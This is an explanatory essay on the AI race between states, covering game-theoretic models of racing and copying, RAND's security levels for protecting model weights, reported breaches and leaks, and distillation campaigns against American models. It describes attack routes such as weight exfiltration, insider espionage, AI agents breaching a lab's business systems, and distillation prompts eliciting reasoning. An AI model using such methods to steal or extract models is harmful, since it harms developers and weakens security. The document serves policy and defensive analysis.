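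If the rival pauses, racing is now better than pausing only if *C* < 0.065/0.135, or about 0.5. If the rival races, the threshold is 0.155/0.015, or about 10. If the copy were as good as the original, both thresholds would disappear and pausing would always be best, because a state would have no reason to take a 15% risk of catastrophe to win something the loser also gets.

Copying also reduces how much the two states need to trust each other. At *C* = 5 without copying, a state does better to pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to pause. With copying, the threshold falls to 12%.

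### What copying does in a longer race

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a similar result for a copy made after the race ends. If the loser can recover half the prize, its enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, which lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42% when *µ* = 1 and there is full information. They list sharing technologies among the ways to reduce enmity.

But a thief can strike before the race ends. In the model, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, so a theft that halves the lead also halves the leader's precautions unless enmity falls too. If the theft halves both, the leader's safety does not change. Copying makes a race safer by making defeat less terrible and more dangerous by making the race closer, and which effect is larger depends on when the copying happens.

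*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the leak of Agent-2 mid-race triggers a sprint to copy and scale the system. The logic is sound enough, because the copy moves DeepCent forward while the race can still be won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put more weight on the calming effect, and conclude that the chance of theft should modestly lower what a state expects to gain by racing. They add that developers might use AI to make their systems secure, which would shrink this effect.

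The example's largest omission is time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) follows two developers month by month. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. The paper also separates two measures that people tend to treat as one. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the *catch-up time* is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. A follower that can copy might cover in two months what took the leader six. A government that looked only at the calendar lag would then greatly overestimate its time for safety work.

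The example also treats both states as equally able to copy, but China currently has more to copy from America than America has from China. If only one state can copy, only that state's thresholds fall. At *C* = 1, the state that can copy would join a mutual pause, but the other would race regardless, so both would race. Copying weakens the leader's reasons for racing only if it also makes the leader's own victory worth less. It probably does, because a superintelligence that the rival also has can't give anyone command of the world.

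Copying might also add dangers. The example keeps the risk of catastrophe at 15% even when two states run the system, but the copier could lose control of its version or strip out the safeguards. The example also assumes that the copy arrives in time and that the copier has the compute to use it. If the winner can disarm the loser within a week, a copy that takes a month to get running doesn't help the loser, and the thresholds go back to 2 and 22.

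Making a lab's AI impossible to copy would not necessarily make its country safer. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for any US superintelligence project. Rivals may keep pace with the project if their spies can get in, but if they are shut out and expect an intolerable defeat, they may resort to force, following the logic of preventive war.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

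People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Promises not to race are useless, since each side would break its own even if it were sure the other would keep its promise. In a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below about 2 and a trust dilemma when *C* is between about 2 and 22.

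RAND, an American research institute, has published a report whose title sounds like a verdict, but Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in fact find that either game is possible. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If one accelerates alone, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay an expected cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

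(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game when the inequality points the other way. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone: its improvement in the odds, multiplied by the gap between first and second place. Taking *x* = 0.1, *A* = 1 and *B* = 0 from the worked example, the dividing line is *c* = 0.4. A copy that raised *B* to 0.5 would halve that to 0.2. Abraham and colleagues recognise the point in their list of limitations, where they note that a large enough second-mover advantage would change the game.

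In the RAND model, unlike the worked example, no danger is great enough to make a country hold back while its rival races. Once one country accelerates, the whole danger *c* is already present, so the other adds none by accelerating too, and it improves its odds. Fear that the rival will race is therefore always reason enough to race. If a second racer did add danger, as Abraham and colleagues say it might, a country that feared the added danger enough would hold back even if its rival raced.

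The game can also run over many rounds, and AGI might arrive in any of them. Cooperation is easier when AGI probably won't arrive in the current round, because steady returns from ordinary AI then matter more than the prize, and each country can punish cheating later. This helps little in a scenario that begins just before a launch, because there may be no later round in which to punish anyone.

Root (2026), also writing for RAND, starts from a bleaker result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his one-shot game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding AGI "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both countries,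 such as misuse and misalignment. In both the most pessimistic of these models and the most hopeful ones, cooperation requires the shared danger to be large relative to the prize.

Katzke and Futerman argue that, if the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is right, an informed state would prefer that nobody built it. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. If so, they say, a rival would see a US project as a threat to its existence and might go to war. Losing control of a system able to overwhelm every other military would also be catastrophic, and such a system would probably have to improve so fast that it would be unusually hard to control. Even if it stayed under control, it would give a handful of Americans decisive power over the rest of the country.

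Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 2 to the racer and 0 to the other if only one races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

Much depends on the figures of 10 and 2 in the worked example. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That seems doubtful, at least for loss of control, because in the example both states race despite a 15% risk if they consider the catastrophe only slightly worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman's argument is a strong reply to anyone who says that superintelligence would be both all-powerful and easy to control, but it is weaker against an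 official who accepts a serious risk because subjugation by the rival seems nearly as bad as extinction.

A 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows how much also depends on what "pause" means. It quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser cannot retaliate. Ash thinks deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50%. In the post's model, if both states pause, the contest stops and neither wins. A state whose rival has paused therefore need not fear defeat, and its only reason to race is the gain from winning. It should hold back if the probability of doom times the badness of doom exceeds the probability of success times the value of winning. With a 15% risk of doom, doom would have to be more than about 5.7 times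 as bad as victory is good, with both measured from the status quo.

That calculation doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, whereas the paused states in Roussel and colleagues' model are still competing, slowly and safely, and one of them eventually wins. The baseline countries in Abraham and colleagues' model are competing too. A treaty that only slows development leaves the prize and much of the fear of losing in place, while one that stops development removes both for as long as it holds. Some of the disagreement over which game the race resembles arises because the two sides have different treaties in mind.

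Not everyone agrees that racing raises the shared danger. Sarah Kreps, in her contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. If she is right, the part of *c* that comes from conflict between great powers is smaller than the others assume, which makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely but its consequences less severe.

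Nearly all these models assume that both governments see the same payoffs, and this is probably their least realistic assumption. Suppose that in the worked example, without copying, one government puts *C* at 1 and the other puts it at 15. The complacent government races whatever happens. The frightened one would much rather that neither raced, but its threshold against a rival that races is about 22, so it races too. If it could count on a copy worth 0.5, its threshold would fall to about 10 and it would stay out.

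## Stealing the weights, and how well laboratories guard them

As the worked example showed, a government that can count on copying its rival's system has less reason to race, provided the copy arrives in time. The most direct way to get a copy is to steal the weights. How hard that is depends on who is trying and how much inconvenience the laboratory will accept to stop them.

### A costly product that fits in a file

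Unlike most expensive products, a trained AI model is itself information, so a thief can copy the finished product and not just the plans for it. A spy who photographs the drawings of a jet engine still needs a factory that can make the turbine blades. A thief who has a model's weights skips the training run, the data collection and most of the research behind them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

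Besides the weights, according to RAND, a thief would need only the compute to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. The compute cost less than half a US cent per thousand *tokens* (words or parts of words) at the time. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, because an engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not a trillion numbers. An illustrative model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, fills a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. Transferring that file takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. The table also includes the eight-terabyte file that Dean's *Security Forecast*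 predicted for a frontier model by December 2026.

| Outgoing speed | 1 terabyte | 8 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 18 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 7 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 74 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 2 years |

At the fastest speed, a theft could be over before anyone had looked into the first alert. At ten megabits per second, the security team has over a week to notice the unusual traffic. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives the team more time to respond, even if the attacker has beaten every other defence. A thief could compress the file and accept a slightly worse model, so the limit needs to be somewhat lower than the original file size suggests.

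A cap like this barely restricts a research team that only needs text from the model, since ten megabits per second can carry about 200,000 English words per second. The cap is much harder to impose on a popular product. A service that produced a trillion words a day would send out about six terabytes of text daily, several times the size of the illustrative model, and the company cannot cap its traffic below what it sells. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

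### RAND's five levels

How secure a laboratory is depends on who is attacking it, so RAND defined five classes of attacker, based on the people, time and money behind an operation, and matched a security level to each. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
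| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The classes differ by more than their budgets suggest. State agencies also have legal cover and can intercept communications. The best of them have access built up over decades and techniques years ahead of anything public.

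RAND listed 38 ways to steal the weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code, misusing credentials or bypassing access controls. Others exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI systems. The rest are traditional espionage: entering the building, tampering with equipment before delivery, and bribing, threatening or planting an employee. A laboratory can have excellent software security and still fall short of SL4 because a supplier or a disgruntled engineer offers an easier way in.

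In 2024, RAND judged it "currently not feasible" to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It thought the necessary defences might take about five years to develop and deploy. More immediately, it advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, set up programmes against insider threats and hire outside teams to attack the system as a real adversary would. RAND thought most of this was feasible within about a year, but frontier companies had not yet done it comprehensively.

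Comparing these budgets with the cost of training a model helps to show when theft is worth the money. A standard state operation at $10 million would have cost about a twentieth of the reported price of training Gemini Ultra, while a billion-dollar operation would have cost five times as much as the training run. A state that could build the same model itself would do better to build it than to spend a billion dollars stealing it. An operation on that scale therefore makes sense mainly for a state that lacks the chips or thinks the model is worth far more than it cost to train. Harris's rival would fall into the second group if it believed that the system would decide who rules the world.

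Time is a tighter constraint than money in his version of the story. An operation that takes years would be too late if it began only when rumours of a launch reached Beijing or Moscow. The rival must already have people or software inside the laboratory or one of its suppliers. *AI 2027* has Russia fail for this reason. A surprise launch is therefore most vulnerable to states that began spying long before the system was ready.

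### What the top level would require

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for SL5, RAND's highest security level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so.

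In this design, researchers work on a network with no outside connection. That network contains *weight enclaves*, which hold the protected models and run only code that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights in even if other security measures fail. Each enclave sits in a single facility, and anything too large to send within the limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

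The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold classified information, including shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another. Staff fall into five tiers of sensitivity, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

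Some of this is not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the host computer or physically tampers with the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for part of that protection, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to reach a chip, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to persuade its suppliers now. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

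Their main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, where the best models are worth more used inside the company than sold to customers. RAND's point about the internet doesn't apply in that case, because a model on a sealed network isn't connected to it. But a company that launches a model has to run it on machines that customers can reach, so much of the protection SL5 could give Harris's system during development would end at launch.

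The defence might also arrive too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years away from building its successor by itself. If either is right, a defence ready in 2028 or 2029 would arrive at about the same time as the models it is meant to protect, or after them.

### The price in money and speed

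Nobody can price SL5 exactly while its requirements are in draft, but the largest costs would be shielded buildings, special hardware and a permanent staff for vetting and monitoring. The industry could probably afford them. Brookings counted $650 billion in AI spending for four American companies in 2026. One per cent of that would be $6.5 billion, over six times the budget of the attacker that SL5 is meant to stop. A company that rents its data centres might find SL5 harder to achieve, since it would need its landlords to rebuild.

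The effect on research speed is more worrying. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, thinks better security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Mehta adds that these measures could slow model development.

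Slow links would most hurt training across several sites. Data centres that train one model together have to exchange updates to its weights, and a full set of updates can be as large as the model. If a link is slow enough that stealing the weights takes nine days, each full exchange would also take nine days. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility of carrying updates between sites on drives once a day, but they concede that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. They have not settled whether anyone can secure a faster long-distance link against a state.

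A rough calculation shows when strict isolation would be worth the slowdown. Suppose a laboratory is seven months ahead, which was Epoch AI's average for the American lead, and isolation slows its research by 10%. It then loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would eliminate the whole lead, isolation is worthwhile once it cuts the annual risk of theft by more than 1.2/7, or about 17 percentage points. If the thief could make up only half the lead, because it lacked compute for example, the threshold would be 34 points. With a 30% slowdown and a theft that eliminates the whole lead, it would be 51 points. The inputs are invented apart from the seven months, but the results suggest that the case for SL5 depends heavily on how much it slows research, so people who agree about the risk of theft can still disagree about whether to adopt it.

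The calculation also leaves out the difference between a company's interests and the country's. A laboratory that slows down alone immediately loses ground to its nearest competitor, usually another American laboratory, while the whole country shares the benefit of keeping the weights from Beijing. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others. This gives some support to Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

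### Where the laboratories stand

In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had found that some of the top laboratories were very poorly protected against espionage. In the most recent assessment, reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026, security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Rosen, who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the story independently.

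Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise rating, because outside reviewers can miss good controls and rate a company too low, or miss bad habits and rate it too high. But the dispute is about whether the company fully meets the standard for stopping criminal gangs and insiders, and stopping a rival state requires a standard two levels higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay about the security of unreleased models, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

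Anthropic does not claim to be able to stop such a state. Its August 2026 Risk Report excludes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, from the scope of its present protections, though Anthropic would still regard a theft by a state as a serious breach. A security specialist's commentary, also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company wrote that no frontier developer currently meets the standard of protecting against them. Anthropic calls its present protections ASL-3, a label of its own that is separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. ASL-3 covers more than theft, and the measures described in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also include filters against misuse of the model for chemical and biological weapons.

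The commentary lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access, a list of permitted software, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged cloud accounts. The list is close to what RAND recommended in 2024. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders cannot judge how well the list describes daily practice.

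Anthropic also expects protecting its weights to get harder. It keeps adding compute from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. As the company checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. A laboratory that blocks imitation without better securing its weights may therefore push the most determined rivals towards theft.

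The August report also describes a case that resembles the scenario. Anthropic had an internal model, called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best released model and was intended only for the company's own use. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary, that the security of the company's weights was "still stuck at ASL-3". Anthropic plans "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers, which it intends to finish by the time its models can automate AI research. Keeping a model in-house reduces the number of machines that hold it, but does not raise its security from ASL-3 to SL5.

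Laboratories have put visible effort into guarding against insider threats. A bandwidth cap cannot stop a trusted engineer from passing on what they remember about how a model was trained. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building that houses its superintelligence laboratory. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined.

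### What thieves have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by an international panel of experts, recorded no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the 2026 incidents described below is a publicly confirmed theft of weights either.

However, RAND counted in 2024 at least one irreversible leak, and possibly two, of the weights of models that were among the world's best at the time. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed a leak of one of its models, which he blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. We can learn little from either case about how well a laboratory could keep a spy out, because both companies had already given copies to outsiders. But both cases show that a company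 cannot regain control of a file once it has spread.

In other cases people gained access to a model without getting its weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, a powerful model on restricted release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the exposure lasted about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. Such a key only lets a person query the model until the company cancels it. Two weeks is longer than the nine days needed to transfer a one-terabyte file at ten megabits per second, so a traffic cap is only useful if someone also monitors the traffic.

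The largest category is theft of secrets other than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022. The files described the company's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to US prosecutors, Ding was meanwhile working with Chinese technology companies and founded one of his own. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. None of the files contained model weights, but a country short of advanced chips might well value the plans for an AI supercomputer more than a model that will be out of date in a year.

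In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* reported that month that the company saw no sign of access to its weights. Constantin lists the bug among cases that have drawn Silicon Valley's attention to state espionage, but the accusation alone does not show that a foreign government was involved. Even if one was, the device would have picked up conversations rather than weights. Conversations can reveal plans and launch dates. One of the scenario's premises is knowing when to act, and recordings would help with that more than a copy of a recent model would.

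Such methods work because much of what a laboratory knows is compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework from weights to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It identified 44 ways to steal these insights and defined five further security levels. The experts consulted for the paper thought exploiting people and sloppy procedures was highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee can give away an insight in a conference talk or over a drink without realising it.

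Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Two years is three halvings, so a rival that stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the compute it would otherwise need. That matters most to a state that cannot buy enough chips. Unlike a set of weights, the methods also help the thief build the next model.

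The best way to protect methods is to tell each person less, which is difficult in a research organisation that depends on sharing ideas. At the top two security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues envisage isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights. A company could reasonably protect its weights at a higher level than its methods, but a rival would then target the methods.

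Some secrets may be worth stealing for reasons unrelated to building AI. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Mehta writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. A foreign intelligence service would want that software, which could be smaller than a terabyte, even if its government thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

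In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The work was part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026).

The following month researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026) gives both companies' accounts. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken Anthropic's bug-bounty rules, while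 Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Cathedral did not get the weights, and keeping business systems apart from research systems is good practice. But three people with a commercial AI model are much nearer the bottom of RAND's scale than the top. A state would have a thousand people and would not announce its success. Salary records and internal messages would also be a useful start for it, because they help to identify employees with debts or grievances.

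The lack of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can easily go unnoticed. The public learns of one only if somebody notices it, works out what the thief took and decides to disclose it. Google took more than a year and a half to discover Ding's copying, even though he was a single employee using a personal account. OpenAI told its staff in 2023 that a hacker had got into its internal messaging system, but the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it the following year. A government that detects a theft may keep quiet to protect its sources or to feed the thief false information. But stock market rules now require listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks, though the US attorney general can allow a delay on national security grounds.

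The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Suppose that, before considering this absence, someone puts the chance of such a theft at 30%. Suppose also that a theft has a 50% chance of being detected, and that whoever detects it has a 50% chance of telling the public. The chance of detection is close to the 46.9% that Dean's workshop respondents gave for the US government learning of a theft within a month. The public would then hear about one theft in four, so hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 24%. If the public heard about nine thefts in ten, hearing of none would lower it to about 4%.

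The behaviour of Chinese companies is somewhat better evidence. Their models have trailed American ones by months, and some of the companies have distilled American models. A company that had a model's weights would have much less need to train its own model on the answers. China's leading laboratories have therefore probably not been working from stolen American weights, but an intelligence agency could have a copy that it has not shared with them.

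## Copying a model through its answers

A competitor that buys access to a model can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation, without having the original's weights. American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run, so the dispute with China is about permission and how much distillation achieves.

### How distillation works

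The copier starts with a model of its own, the *student*, which has usually already learned from a great deal of ordinary text. It sends the stronger model, the *teacher*, a large number of prompts, mostly in the areas where it wants to improve. It collects the answers and throws out those that look wrong or useless. Then it adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the remaining answers itself. Training tries to make the following quantity, called the *loss*, as small as possible:

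*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ)

*x* is a prompt, *y* is the teacher's answer to it, and *N* is the number of these pairs. θ stands for the student's weights, and *p*(*y* | *x*; θ) is the probability that a student with those weights replies to *x* with exactly *y*. The Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the pairs. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the minus sign keeps the loss from being negative.

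A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the student gives each token in a three-token answer a probability of 0.5, the answer adds 2.08 to the sum before averaging. Once training has raised each probability to 0.9, the answer adds only 0.32.

In the textbook version of the method, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, for instance 96% for "Canberra" and 3% for "Sydney" after a question about Australia's capital. An outsider who pays for answers generally sees only "Canberra", so each answer carries less information. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences against copying, lists the missing probabilities among the differences between the two methods. Copiers compensate by asking for more answers and by trying to get the step-by-step reasoning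 behind them, which shows the student how to reach an answer.

Copying a model through its answers does not give the copier the teacher's weights. Two networks of different sizes and designs can give the same answers, so a set of answers does not determine the weights that produced it. The copier ends up with a different model that behaves similarly on the kinds of prompts it tried. However, *DistillGuard* cites work from 2024 that used carefully chosen queries to recover only a small part of commercial models, the projection layer, which is the final step that turns a model's internal state into scores for possible tokens.

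### What a student learns

In early 2025, DeepSeek trained four smaller Qwen models on answers from its own R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sizes are in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
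|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the easier of the two mathematics tests, even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score. On GPQA it gets 33.8%, where guessing among the four choices would get 25%. The MATH scores alone therefore make distillation look like a more complete copy of R1 than it was. The scores also include whatever the Qwen models could do before distillation, and DeepSeek had complete access to the teacher, which a foreign customer of Anthropic or OpenAI would not have.

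Narrow skills with checkable answers seem to transfer best, while broad factual knowledge transfers badly, especially to a small student model. Epoch AI says that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own trial and error. The copier still has to build the practice tasks and run that training itself, though it can use the teacher model to invent tasks or grade the student's attempts.

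Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy, as Epoch AI acknowledges. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, so if Epoch AI is right, distillation would narrow that gap considerably but not close it.

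A government that wants particular skills may not mind if a copied model lacks the original's general knowledge, because a system can do a single military job well without it. In August 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

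### The laboratories' accusations

In February 2026, three American companies said that others had been distilling their models. OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony that April. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

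Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account. The company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It later reported another campaign, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, that ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 and averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day.

Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The table's last column applies that rate to the other companies, so its figures for them are only rough estimates.

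| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Tokens at MiniMax's rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 100 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 220 billion |

For comparison, distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens. MiniMax and Alibaba would have got far more than that from Claude, but DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, would have got less than a third of it. DeepSeek may have taken additional tokens from other companies' models. Its requests were also unusually well targeted. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and others asked it to grade work against a rubric, which is useful for reinforcement learning.

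Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. If Anthropic has described this evidence correctly, it is fairly strong evidence of who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check the logs. Anthropic also competes with these firms and argues that the attacks strengthen the case for export controls, which it already favoured.

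A disguised account does not by itself show that someone is copying the model. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so anyone there who wants it has to go through resellers called transfer stations, which hide where a request comes from. Lawfare reports that their customers include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests. Anthropic says it tells the two apart by looking for huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at the same narrow skill.

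### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) made their own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, across millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

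Most of the supporting detail lists the models each company drew on and the skills it wanted. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agencies also described how the companies bought subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

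At least one of the lists contains a mistake. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and more than half a year after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3. The error does not undermine the general charge, which matches what the laboratories reported, but it is a reason not to rely on any single entry in the lists.

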